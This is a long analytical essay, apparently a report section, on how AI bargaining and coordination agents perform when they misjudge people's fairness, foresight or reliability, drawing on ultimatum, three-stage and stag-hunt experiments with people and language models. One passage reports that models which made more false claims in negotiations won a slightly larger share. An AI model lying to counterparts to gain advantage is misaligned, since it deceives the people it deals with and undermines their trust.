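Offering 10 to students is almost the right decision. Offering 30 earns the agent about 59.5 on average, and offering 10 would earn more if just over 66% of students accepted it. In fact 60% did, so a modest change in the situation could make 10 the calibrated offer. Larger sums might do this, since Oosterbeek and colleagues found that they lower refusal rates. Competition between responders has a similar effect. In an experiment described by CORE Econ, two responders faced the same offer and the proposer needed only one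 of them to accept. Accepted offers averaged 26% of the money, against 43% with a single responder. Responders had less reason to refuse because one refusal no longer guaranteed that the proposer got nothing. In a setting like that, an agent that expects responders to be self-interested may be nearly right, and the responder gets little from a calibrated agent too.

An agent can also err by using real data about the wrong people. If it applies the students' curve to farmers, it offers 30, which costs it 21.2 and the farmer 22.8. If it applies the farmers' curve to students, it offers 40, which costs it 5.5 and gains the student 10.5. An agent that is unsure which group it faces therefore has a selfish reason to offer 40. It cannot rely on nationality to identify the group, because rural Missourians in the same research refused low offers even more often than the Kenyan farmers did.

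The costs are smaller when the agent is compared with a human proposer. Based on the offers CORE Econ charts, human proposers left the students with about 17 on average and the farmers with about 27. By that comparison, an agent that offers 10 costs a student about 11, rather than 19.5, and a farmer about 27. Both groups would have done better with a calibrated agent than with the people they faced, many of whom offered less than would have earned them the most. About a fifth of the students offered nothing.

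People can also offer more than is in their interest. Qi and colleagues had people make offers to a computer that accepted each amount with a fixed probability, chosen so that the smallest offer paid best. Even participants who could see the probabilities offered substantially more than that. Those who were strongly averse to risk, or who handled probabilities badly in a separate test, offered more than the rest. In a market like this, replacing human proposers with calibrated agents would leave responders worse off.

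### Why people refuse

In *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, Cooper and Dutcher combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly. Experienced responders refused low offers more often and high offers less often. An agent that treats refusals of low offers as slips would therefore wrongly expect them to become rarer as people gain experience.

The acceptance rates are also evidence against slips as the explanation for refusals, because slips alone cannot push acceptance of a positive offer below half. The farmers accepted offers of 10 and 20 far less than half the time. The students' results are harder to judge. With λ at about 0.04, the quantal response model predicts that 60% accept an offer of 10, 69% accept 20 and 77% accept 30, which is not far from what the students did. But it also predicts that half accept an offer of zero, and no student did.

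The usual explanation is that people dislike unequal splits. The economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula for this in 1999. If player *i* receives *x*ᵢ and the other player receives *x*ⱼ, player *i*'s payoff is

Uᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α · max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β · max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0),

where α measures how much the player minds having less than the other and β how much the player minds having more. With 100 to split, an offer *x* below 50 leaves the responder 100 − 2*x* behind. Refusing gives both players zero, for a payoff of zero. The responder therefore refuses when

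*x* − α(100 − 2*x*) < 0, which is the same as *x* < 100α / (1 + 2α).

The bicycle buyer counted each dollar below half as a 50-cent loss. Each of those dollars widens the gap between the two sides by two dollars, so the buyer's α is 0.25. The formula then gives a minimum acceptable offer of 16.7, which is why $183 was the highest whole-dollar price the buyer would willingly pay.

A responder needs an α above 0.125 to refuse 10, above 0.33 to refuse 20, above 0.75 to refuse 30 and above 2 to refuse 40. If we assume that nobody made a mistake, we can infer from the acceptance rates how α varies within each group. About 60% of the students had an α below 0.125, and only 15% had one above 0.75. Every farmer had an α above 0.125, and nearly half had one above 0.75. An agent that expects everybody to be self-interested is in effect setting α to zero for all of them.

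The formula misses some things that an agent would need to know. It predicts that a responder would refuse 49 only with an α above 24, so almost everybody should accept 49 as readily as 50. In the classroom data, however, acceptance jumps by about 20 percentage points, to 94%, when the split is exactly equal. A proposer who offered 50 instead of 49 would therefore raise their average gain from about 38 to 47. The formula also can't explain why, according to CORE Econ, people in Papua New Guinea commonly refused offers of more than half. Fehr and Schmidt keep β below 1, which makes even an offer of 100 worth accepting. CORE Econ suggests that some of these people wanted to avoid the social debt that comes with a large gift.

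### Whether lost money overstates the harm

The Fehr-Schmidt formula puts a value on unfairness as well as money, so we can use it to check whether a responder who refuses 10 is harmed, even though they chose to get nothing. We compare a student who is offered 10 with the same student offered the calibrated 30.

Counting only money overstates the harm to people who refuse the lower offer and understates it for those who grudgingly accept. A student with an α of 0.5 values the offer of 30 at 10, since it leaves a gap of 40. This student refuses the offer of 10 and ends up with zero, which is a loss of 10 in value but 30 in money. A student with an α of 1 refuses both offers and loses nothing. A student with an α of 0.1 accepts both, valuing them at 26 and 2. This student loses 24 in value but only 20 in money, because the lower offer also widens the gap.

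The acceptance rates aren't enough to calculate each person's exact α, but they do limit the average. By the formula, the students' average loss is between about 13 and 20, compared with 19.5 in money. For farmers, who would otherwise have received an offer of 40, it is between about 14 and 29, compared with 38.4 in money. Counting only money may be roughly right for the students, but it exaggerates the harm to the farmers by at least a third.

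These figures don't include any satisfaction people get from punishing a greedy proposer, which would reduce the harm further. They also assume that one person's dislike of inequality can be compared with another's, which is open to dispute. Still, the harm remains even though the responder chose to refuse. A quarter of the students would have refused 10 and accepted 30, so the agent's mistake deprived them of a deal they wanted. The principal also loses money whenever the responder refuses, despite having chosen neither the offer nor the refusal.

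### What language models offer

The evidence on language models as proposers is mixed. Teo's review includes a bargaining study in which better reasoners came closer to the theoretical solution, which would mean lower offers, but it also includes evidence of models making more equal offers than people do. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, describes experiments by Dvorak and colleagues in which ChatGPT made decisions for participants in five games, including the ultimatum game, and reports that its choices were mostly cooperative and generous.

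Even telling models to be greedy doesn't reliably make them propose the theoretical offer. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, told six models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, to act as greedy, fair or selfless players. The greedy and selfless agents nearly always chose a strategy that fitted the instruction, but their final splits were less extreme than the researchers expected of greedy or selfless people. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences moderates the models' behaviour. Their game allowed up to five rounds, so a greedy first offer risked less than in a single-offer game.

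Both players in that study were language models, and they reached a deal in 94% of games even when both were greedy. A firm that tested its agent only against other models could easily conclude that low offers are safe. If the agent will deal with people, its estimate of how likely each offer is to be accepted has to come from data on which offers people refuse.

The form of the question also changes the offers. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models play a set of games that included the ultimatum game. Replacing open answers with multiple choice significantly changed the models' decisions in about half of the games, and assigning the model an occupation changed its preferences. The study also distinguishes being rational in the sense of consistent from being rational in the sense of self-interested. When GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3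 divided points between themselves and another player at varying exchange rates, their choices were almost perfectly consistent, more so than people's usually are. A player can be perfectly consistent and still generous, so such consistency doesn't predict low offers.

An agent that offers 50 to a student may expect people to refuse anything lower, or it may simply favour equal splits. If the best offer was 30, offering 50 costs the principal 9.5 on average and gives the student an extra 24.5. To tell which explanation is right, a tester can state in the prompt that 90% of responders accept an offer of 10. An agent that was only avoiding refusals will then lower its offer.

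### Offers from machines

The acceptance rates for students and farmers come from offers made by people. Studies conflict on whether people respond the same way to offers from machines.

In a 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, people reacted worse to low offers from humans than to low offers from computers. The researchers attributed this to computers having no intentions, which makes their low offers less insulting. Later results are mixed, and *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reviews several of them. In a one-off game by Ozkes and colleagues (2024), people treated human and algorithmic opponents much the same overall, but they were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. In a repeated game by Borthakur and colleagues (2025), people refused low offers more often, and generous offers less often, when they came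 from an AI rather than a human.

In a study with more than 3,000 participants, Dvorak and colleagues also found that responders raised their minimum acceptable offers when they knew that a language model was proposing. In all five games, people who knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other player were less trusting and cooperative, and both sides earned less. According to Petrova, participants expected the model to be self-serving, so they overestimated its self-interest much as an agent can overestimate theirs. When participants were unsure whether they faced a person or a model, they behaved as they would with a person, and earnings did not fall.

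In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked participants to rate how appropriate each possible decision was. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, which encouraged them to report the shared norm and not just their own opinion. In the American part of the study, about 1,500 participants judged refusing a low offer equally appropriate whether the offer came from a person or from a language model acting for a person. They considered it more appropriate to refuse an offer of more than half when a model made the offer. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think an agent should not give away too much of its principal's money. In the British part, recipients could not refuse a split, and participants judged most splits, including all the selfish ones, less appropriate when a model made them.

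The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Niszczota and Antoniou measured norms, while the others measured choices, and a person may refuse an offer in anger without thinking it right to refuse. In a repeated game like Borthakur and colleagues', people can also refuse in order to get a better offer next time, a reason they lack in a one-off game. A computer in 2003 probably seemed less capable of treating somebody unfairly than a language model does now.

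Who receives the AI's share also matters, because refusing an offer costs another person money only if the AI is acting for someone. In Fu and colleagues' own experiment, which allowed counteroffers, people became more willing to accept unfair offers from an AI when its earnings might go to another participant. Commercial agents bargain on someone's behalf, so experiments in which a person benefits from the AI's earnings are a better guide to how people will respond to them.

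Acceptance curves leave out people who avoid the agent altogether, so a firm that counted only refused offers would miss the losses this causes. Fu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Erlei and colleagues in which many responders preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI even when the choice cost them money.

The direction of the effect matters a lot to both sides. If every student's minimum acceptable offer is 10 higher against an agent than against a person, the agent's best offer rises from 30 to 40. An agent that keeps using the curve for human proposers and offers 30 loses an average of 5.5 compared with offering 40, and the student loses 14.5. Suppose instead that students are more forgiving of machines, so that 67% accept an offer of 10, up from 60%, and nothing else changes. A calibrated agent would then offer 10, and the student's average gain would fall from 25.5 to 6.7.

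## Negotiations over several rounds

In the ultimatum game, a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. In most real negotiations, the person who refuses can make a counteroffer, so an agent that opens too low may still get a deal later. But waiting usually costs something, as it did for the bicycle buyer who faced another bus fare.

### Breakdown, delay and division

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, split an agent's results into two factors. If failed talks are worth zero to the agent, then

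agent's average gain = share of talks that end in a deal × average gain from a deal.

A low average gain can mean that an agent drives people away or that it closes every deal on poor terms. Zhang and colleagues had 13 language-model agents negotiate prices with simulated counterparts. The leading models closed nearly all possible deals but differed in how much they gained from them.

The formula covers only one side, and it doesn't separate out delay. To follow both sides, we can start from the surplus that they would share if they agreed at once:

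surplus = agent's average gain + person's average gain + loss from breakdown + loss from delay.

The loss from breakdown is the surplus multiplied by the share of talks that fail. The loss from delay is how much less late deals are worth than immediate ones, averaged over all talks. Both losses reduce the two sides' combined gain, whereas a change in how they divide the surplus only shifts value from one side to the other.

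Walking away is correct when no deal would suit both sides, so Zhang and colleagues score those cases separately. When the parties negotiate several issues at once, even a prompt deal can waste value if its terms are badly chosen. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 23 pairs of business students negotiated a job offer with each other and achieved 87% of the largest joint gain available.

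Negotiators can reach a deal almost every time and still lose a large part of the surplus to delay. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine language models bargained with each other over supply contracts and reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and the delay used up 21% to 34% of the maximum surplus, depending on how patient the two sides were. Liang and Xu treat the cost of waiting in their game as a stress test, not as an estimate of how impatient real firms are.

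An agent that expects people to be more self-interested than they are can cause any of these losses. If the other person refuses its low offer, the talks may break down or the agreement may be delayed. If the person accepts, the offer affects only the division, and the agent's principal may be pleased with it.

### The equilibrium of a three-stage game

Fu and colleagues had players divide 100 points in up to three stages. In stage 1, player 1 offers player 2 some of the points and keeps the rest. If player 2 refuses, player 2 makes an offer in stage 2. If player 1 refuses that, player 1 makes a final offer in stage 3, and if player 2 refuses it, both get nothing. Each stage of delay multiplies the value of a player's points by a discount factor, which is 0.6 for player 1 and 0.4 for player 2. Player 1 loses less by waiting and so has the stronger position.

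We can find the subgame-perfect equilibrium by starting with the last stage and assuming that both players care only about points.

1. In stage 3, player 2 accepts any offer, even zero, because refusing also pays zero. Player 1 keeps all 100 points, which are by then worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.
2. In stage 2, player 1 accepts any offer worth at least 36. Each point is now worth 0.6 to player 1, so player 2 has to offer 36 / 0.6 = 60. Player 2 keeps 40 points, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.
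3. In stage 1, player 2 accepts any offer of at least 16. Player 1 offers 16 and keeps 84.

The game should therefore end at once, with an 84–16 split. The opening offer is 100 × δ₂ × (1 − δ₁), where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two discount factors.

The two kinds of overestimation have opposite effects on this offer. Expecting player 2 to think ahead raises it to 16, because a player 2 who cared only about points and never thought about the later stages would accept almost nothing in stage 1. Assuming that player 2 is purely self-interested keeps the offer that low.

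Suppose player 2 would refuse fewer than *m* points in the final stage because such an offer seems unfair. Player 1 then keeps 100 − *m* in that stage, so player 2 can offer less in stage 2, and the same steps give an opening offer of 16 + 0.24*m*. Even if everyone insisted on half the points in stage 3, the opening offer would rise only to 28. An agent that accounted for fairness only in the last stage would still open far below what people usually offer each other, because people care about fairness in the first stage too.

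Fu and colleagues took the game from a 1989 experiment by Ochs and Roth, who found that people's play did not closely match the equilibrium. Fu and colleagues also describe a 1996 study by Weg and others in which better outside options moved people's demands in the direction theory predicts, but the demands stayed far from the predicted levels. So an agent that relies on equilibrium may correctly predict which way people's demands will shift when circumstances change and still make the wrong offer.

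### How people and GPT-5.4 played it

The experiment took place at the University of Osaka in March 2026, with 78 participants in three groups of 26. One group bargained with each other. The other two bargained with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which had instructions to earn as many points as possible. In one of these groups, nobody was paid for the model's points, while in the other, another participant could be. Everyone played ten rounds and received 40 yen for each point they earned in one randomly chosen round.

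When GPT-5.4's points earned nothing for anyone, 128 of its 130 opening offers were 40 and only one was 16. People accepted 86% of its opening offers, close to the 88% they accepted from each other. When the model's earnings could go to a person, it again nearly always offered 40, and people accepted 98%.

That last group also had a 50% chance of receiving an AI agent's earnings from another participant's game instead of their own. Refusing an offer therefore cost them, on average, only half as much of their own pay, which should have made refusals more common. Refusals became rarer instead, plausibly because participants were concerned for the other participant. The instructions did not state explicitly that someone else could be paid for the model's points, but 24 of the 26 participants said afterwards that they had known.

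From the stage at which each round ended, we can estimate how many of the 100 points each group lost.

| | Rounds | Ended without a deal | Lost to breakdown | Lost to delay | Left for the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 130 | 8.5% | 8.5 | 2.2 | 89.4 |
| People with GPT-5.4 | 260 | 1.9% | 1.9 | 5.9 to 8.4 | 89.6 to 92.2 |
| People with GPT-5.4, whose earnings could go to a person | 260 | 0% | 0.0 | 4.0 to 5.8 | 94.2 to 96.0 |

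The ranges arise because Fu and colleagues report only the humans' average earnings for rounds with the model. A stage 2 deal is worth 40 to 60 points in total, and a stage 3 deal is worth 16 to 36, depending on who gets the points.

Negotiations with GPT-5.4 failed far less often than those between people, but delays cancelled most or nearly all of the resulting gain. Failure rates alone would therefore make the model look much more efficient than it was.

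After one side refused an opening offer, 11 of 15 pairs of people never reached a deal, compared with 5 of 38 pairs of a person and the model. Fifteen pairs is a small sample. People who faced the model also reported less anger and disappointment, which may have made it easier to keep bargaining.

More than half of the delays began with a refusal by GPT-5.4. In the group where its points counted for nobody, it refused 20 of people's opening offers, and people refused 18 of its offers. In the other group, it refused 21 opening offers, and people refused three of its offers.

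Judged by the model's own instructions, most of these refusals were mistakes. Fu and colleagues later gave it every possible opening offer 100 times, and it accepted 30 points only 62% of the time. After refusing, it usually proposed to keep 40 points, which would be worth 16. If the other player turned that down, even all 100 points in stage 3 would be worth only 16. So it was giving up 30 points for no more than 16, which no forecast of human behaviour could justify. The cause must be how the model chose between its options or a dislike of unequal splits, so predicting human behaviour better would not fix it.

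Fu and colleagues also looked for signs of fairness in people's refusals by counting how often people made counteroffers that would leave them with less than they had just refused. This happened in all 18 refusals of the model's offers but only 11 of 15 refusals between people. The comparison is less informative than it seems, because even keeping all 100 points in stage 2 is worth only 40 to player 2, so anyone who refuses 40 and then offers the model anything will end up with less.

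### What the offers of 40 show

The equilibrium ultimatum in this game was an opening offer of 16 points. GPT-5.4 made that offer once in 260 rounds across the two groups, so the claim that language models make such offers is wrong for this model in this game. People didn't make them either, offering an average of 41.7 points to each other and 38 to the model.

The model's offers don't prove that it had an accurate picture of people, though. Fu and colleagues asked it for an opening offer another 260 times and had it explain each one. In one typical explanation, the model calculated that a self-interested player would do better to accept any offer of at least 17 than to refuse, then proposed 40 to make acceptance attractive. Its explanations rarely mentioned fairness.

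That explanation also contained a mistake. According to that explanation, the best player 2 could hope for after refusing was all 100 points in stage 3, but player 2 could actually hope for up to 40 points in stage 2. Both amounts are worth 16 only because of the discount factors that Fu and colleagues chose. If player 1's factor were 0.9, the equilibrium offer would be 4, but the model's argument would still give 16.

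Asking for an explanation also changed the offers. The model proposed 40 in 75% of these extra runs and 16 in 10% of them, whereas it proposed 16 only once in the experiment's 260 rounds. Similarly, step-by-step reasoning moved models' forecasts towards the rational rule in the gambling study. Fu and colleagues left the model's reasoning effort at its default setting, so the model might have offered 16 more often if set to reason for longer.

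An agent that knows little about people has a good reason to open with an offer of 40, because player 2 cannot earn more by refusing it, however optimistic they are about the later stages. The agent does not need to predict how far ahead people will think, but it does need some confidence that 40 will not offend them.

It is harder to say whether 40 was the best offer. If we count refusals as worth nothing, offering 40 earned the model about 52 points a round, and offering 16 would have earned more if over 62% of people had accepted. If every refusal had led to the equilibrium deal in stage 2, worth 36 to the model, that threshold would fall to about 43%. We can't tell from the experiment how many people would have accepted 16. But 65% of the American students in the ultimatum game accepted 20, so an agent that opened at 16 might not have lost much, and might even have gained.

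People who received the model's opening offers earned 36.7 points on average, so someone who accepted 16 points would have been about 21 points worse off, or roughly 830 yen if that round was chosen for payment. As in the ultimatum game, the agent's principal has much less at stake in this choice than the person receiving the offer.

On average, participants did no worse against GPT-5.4 than against another person. Those who made the opening offer earned 56.3 points against the model and 51.4 against a person, while those who received it earned 36.7 and 38.0, respectively. The average across the two roles was 46.5 points against the model and 44.7 against a person.

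With practice, people also lowered their opening offers by nearly a point a round and became more willing to accept offers below half. By the later rounds they accepted almost all such offers from the model. This matches what Cooper and Dutcher found for fairly high offers. An agent that learned its acceptance curve from beginners would soon be giving away more than it needed to. Before playing, the participants had also wrongly expected GPT-5.4 to make higher offers and agreement to take longer.

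All of these results come from one model, one prompt and one pair of discount factors. The discount factors gave an unusually strong position to the player who made the first offer.

### Agents programmed to expect that people accept any gain

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, built an agent that assumes self-interest outright. Each of the three players in their game starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while the other colours have a private value for each player, between 10 cents and $1. Over nine turns, players propose swaps of one colour for another, which either of the other two players can accept. At the end, each player earns the increase in their chips' value.

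The researchers call their agent Bayesian because it assigns a probability to each set of values the other players might have and revises those probabilities as it learns more. On its turn, it multiplies its own gain from each possible swap by the probability that at least one other player would gain too, and it proposes the swap with the highest result. It assumes that players accept any swap that gains them something, however little, and refuse all others. After each response, it rules out every set of values under which that response would contradict this assumption.

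Groups of three Bayesian agents achieved between 74% and 80% of the largest possible surplus, depending on the number of colours. Groups drawn from 216 human participants played games with the same starting conditions and did clearly worse. With three colours, people achieved 59% and GPT-4o agents 62%. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered, whereas GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, and the other GPT-4o agents usually accepted.

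The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and the other agents often refused because the proposer didn't yet know their values and had asked for too much. The agents had judged each other's motives correctly, since each assumed the others would accept any gain and, within the group, they all did. A refusal used up one of nine turns, but the proposer learned something from it, so a high refusal rate was part of a successful strategy.

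Qian and colleagues never put Bayesian agents in the same group as people, so we can only infer what would happen in a mixed group. People would probably refuse swaps more often than the agents did. A human player sees how many chips change hands but not how much the proposer gains, so a request for five chips in return for two looks greedy even when both sides would profit.

The agent would probably also learn the wrong lessons from those refusals. Say that a green chip is worth 50 cents to the other player and a red chip is worth 20 cents, and the agent offers one green chip for two red ones. The player would gain 10 cents but refuses because the swap seems unfair. The agent concludes that red chips must be worth at least 25 cents each to this player, which rules out the true value no matter what evidence comes later. The agent might then offer more than it needs to for red chips, or give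 up on swaps that would help both sides. A player who accepted a losing swap by mistake would mislead the agent in the same way.

These errors would waste turns and lower the total surplus, but people might not bear the whole loss. An agent that misreads a refusal as a sign of a high valuation may improve its next offer, which rewards the person for refusing. The agent also accepts any offer that leaves it better off, so a person who noticed this could offer it very little each time.

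The effect might also be small. When Qian and colleagues asked participants to describe their strategies, 112 responses mentioned maximizing profit and only 56 mentioned collaboration. If most people in a mixed group judged a swap by their own profit, the agents' assumption would be roughly right and they would keep much of their advantage. Qian and colleagues see no reason to expect the agents' methods to carry over to real negotiations, especially repeated ones that depend on trust.

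### When the agent gets the larger share

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5 against students who had just completed a negotiation course at an American business school. In the first exercise, a student tried to sell a small property to the model, and they negotiated only the price, over up to six rounds of messages. They reached a deal in 92% of 89 sessions. In the main analysis, which covered 68 sessions, the students got 39.7% of the surplus and GPT-5 got 60.3%.

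The second exercise was a job negotiation over several terms, including salary, start date and location. Of 55 sessions, 93% ended in a deal. The students got 53.8% of the surplus in the 40 sessions analysed, which is not significantly different from half. They had been coached for this kind of negotiation just beforehand. GPT-5 also had added software that tracked what the student seemed to want and planned each message.

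The 60–40 split in the price haggle does not by itself show that GPT-5 took the students for purely self-interested players who would accept a small share, because an agent that correctly predicted that students would settle for 40% would have aimed for the same split. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how often students refused and whether the agent would have earned more by asking for less.

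On that test, GPT-5 doesn't look mistaken. It reached a deal in 92% of negotiations and earned about 56% of the available surplus on average, counting the failed negotiations as zero. An agent that closed every deal with an equal split would have earned 50%. With the same share of each deal, GPT-5 would have earned less than that only if its deal rate had fallen below 83%.

The seller's and buyer's price limits overlapped, so a deal was possible in all seven sessions of the price haggle that failed. But Zhu and colleagues did not have students play that exercise against each other, and without a human failure rate we can't tell how many of the failures were due to the agent.

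An agent can also win a large share for reasons that have little to do with its forecast of people, such as haggling better or lying. When Zhu and colleagues had models negotiate with each other over several issues, those that made more false claims than their opponents got a slightly larger share, and models often lied more when price was the only issue. The principal's instructions matter too. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the patience levels the prompts assigned to each side accounted for 90% of the variation in the division that their experimental design could explain.

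Overestimating people can reduce the agent's share. The bicycle agent that expected too much foresight ended up with less than a calibrated agent would have.

A 2026 supply-chain study by Chen and Huang, *Haggling with a bot*, suggests that the division depends on the conditions of the negotiation as well as on the agent. Human retailers bargained over a wholesale price and a quantity with language models acting as suppliers. According to Fu and colleagues, the results in most conditions resembled those of negotiations between people. The models secured higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, without conversation. If the models had one fixed, mistaken view of people, we might expect to see its effects in the other conditions too. Liang and Xu report that the models in this study also needed to be told a minimum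 acceptable profit before they behaved stably, which we would not expect of a consistent equilibrium player.

Researchers tested automated negotiators on people long before language models could hold a conversation. Fu and colleagues note that most of these negotiations covered several issues or took place by chat, so the results are hard to compare with the equilibrium of a simple bargaining game. One early result is still relevant to failed negotiations. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained a neural network to divide books, hats and balls with a partner by talking. One version only learned to imitate human negotiators, while another also practised against a program to maximize its score. The second version held out longer for good terms. This worked well against the program, but people walked away without a deal more often than they did with the first version, even though that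 earned them nothing.

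## Coordination plans that rely on people playing their part

Unlike negotiators, who want different shares of a surplus, people trying to coordinate mostly want the same outcome, but each has to commit before knowing whether the others will. A plan can therefore be an equilibrium and the best outcome for everyone, but still be too risky to follow if the others might not do their part.

### The stag hunt

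The standard example is the stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose an agent and a person each get 10 if both follow a joint plan, but either one gets 0 if they follow it alone. Each can instead take a safe option worth 6 whatever the other does.

Both following the plan is a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. Both taking the safe option is another. If the person follows the plan with probability *p*, the agent earns 10*p* on average by following it, which beats the certain 6 from the safe option only if *p* is above 60%. An agent that believes *p* is 99% when it is really 50% will follow the plan and earn 5 on average, 1 less than the safe option.

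This mistake hurts the agent's principal but helps the person. Since the agent always follows the plan, people who follow it get 10 and the rest get 6, an average of 8. A calibrated agent would have played safe, leaving the people who tried the plan with nothing and lowering the average to 3. People lose more when the agent trusts them too little. If 80% would follow the plan but the agent expects only 50%, it plays safe and loses 2, while the person's average falls from 9.2 to 1.2.

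The person loses that protection when the agent only gives advice. If the advice is to rely on someone who turns up half the time, a person who follows it averages 5 instead of 6, and the agent risks nothing.

The safe option is the best response for anyone who doubts that the other player will join, so taking it isn't necessarily a mistake. A level-1 player, who expects the other to choose at random, plays safe here, and so do players at every higher level. The overconfident agent assumes that people will see which plan is best, trust each other to see it too, and carry it out without mistakes.

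### Plans that need many people

If a plan needs ten people to all do their part, and each does so 95% of the time with independent lapses, the plan succeeds 59.9% of the time (0.95¹⁰). An agent that expects 99% from each person expects the plan to succeed 90% of the time. It overestimates each person's reliability by four percentage points and the plan's chance of success by about 30. A test of the agent's forecasts for individuals could easily miss a four-point error.

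An agent can know people's average reliability and still misjudge a plan that needs all of them. If ten people each do their part 95% of the time, independently of one another, the plan succeeds 60% of the time. If nine never fail and one fails half the time, the average is still 95%, but the plan succeeds only 50% of the time. The plan fails less often when lapses happen together. If the only risk is a train strike that keeps everyone at home 5% of the time, it succeeds 95% of the time. Allowing for one absence also helps, because if any nine of the ten independent people are enough, the success rate rises from 60% to 91%.

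Some plans still work well when a few people don't follow them. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take either a detour or a bridge. The detour always takes 30 minutes. The bridge takes 20 minutes with up to 600 cars, plus a minute for every ten cars beyond that. Without guidance, self-interested drivers fill the bridge until it is as slow as the detour, and everyone takes 30 minutes. A navigation agent that sends 400 of them by the detour cuts the average to 24 minutes. If 5% of those 400 take the bridge instead, the average rises only to about 25 minutes.

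The drivers who ignore the agent are acting rationally, because each saves eight minutes, while the 600 who were supposed to use the bridge lose two minutes each. An agent that expected full obedience would have overestimated people's cooperativeness, not their rationality. Forecasts based on self-interest might work quite well here, as equilibrium forecasts do in the market-entry games that Camerer and colleagues discuss.

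### What groups of people do

The best-known evidence on coordination failure comes from a weakest-link game, in which the lowest effort anyone makes limits what the whole group achieves. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. In each round a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

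The players are in equilibrium whenever they all choose the same one of the seven effort levels, and they all prefer the equilibrium at 7. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that first choices varied widely and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% of the students were choosing the lowest effort.

The students understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose the highest level immediately, and 96% did by the fifth round. When effort became costly again, 84% dropped to the lowest level within five rounds, even though they had just seen almost everyone choose the highest.

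With the same costly payoffs, 90% of students in fixed pairs reached the highest effort within seven rounds. A short calculation suggests why group size matters. If the others choose only 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays more on average than choosing 1 when the chance that all of them choose 7 is above 50%. A single partner therefore has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7, while each of 15 others, deciding independently, has to be more than 95% likely. Keeping the same partner also matters, because pairs whose members changed every round showed no clear trend. An agent that expects people to find the best equilibrium would be right about the fixed pairs but badly wrong about the large groups.

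Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, list several experiments that reproduced the collapse in groups as small as six. But they conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in and outside the laboratory. People coordinated better when the best outcome paid more or effort cost less. More rounds and smaller steps between effort levels also seemed to help.

Communication had a particularly strong effect in a stag hunt that Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross ran in 1992. The joint plan paid 1,000 and the safe option 800, so joining was worthwhile only if the other player was more than 80% likely to join. Players met a new partner each time. Coordination failure was common when players could not communicate and remained significant when only one could send a message, but it disappeared when both could. An agent that always expected failure would therefore miss plans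 that a short exchange of messages could make safe. Devetag and Ortmann could not measure how much each condition matters, partly because few experimenters had changed one thing at a time.

### Language models that did not take turns

Researchers have often tested language models on the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which the two players prefer different joint outcomes. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each player earns 10 points if they go together to that player's favourite, 7 if they go together to the other's, and nothing if they go separately. People who play repeatedly often settle into taking turns.

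Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two players' favourite options for ten rounds, starting with GPT-4's. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only five rounds. Each would have earned 85 points if GPT-4 had followed the pattern. Instead, GPT-4 earned 50 and the program earned 35, so the program lost more than GPT-4 did.

It did give way in six of ten rounds against a program that always insisted on the other option. That program earned 60, more than the partner that offered to take turns.

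Wrong predictions do not seem to explain this. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it got the pattern right from the fifth round on, or from the third when it predicted as an onlooker. Like the open-weight models that Sobotka and colleagues probed, GPT-4 played worse than it could have with the information it had.

The researchers then had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 began to take turns in the fifth round and matched the program's choice in eight of the ten rounds. We calculate from that pattern that GPT-4 earned 71 points and the program 65.

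The method also helped people. In an experiment, 195 participants each played ten rounds against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step, knowing only that their opponent might be a person or a machine. With the step, participants earned 0.74 points more per round in the Battle of the Sexes, and the two sides chose the same option more often. Participants' scores in the prisoner's dilemma hardly differed. The prediction step also made people more likely to think they were playing a human, which may have changed how they played.

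The study provides limited evidence about human reliability for two reasons. The researchers excluded 21 players who had failed to choose within 20 seconds, although a missed deadline is the kind of lapse that can make a plan fail. Also, nobody played against another person, so although Teo's review lists the game as one in which models do worse than people, the human side of that comparison has to come from earlier studies of turn-taking.

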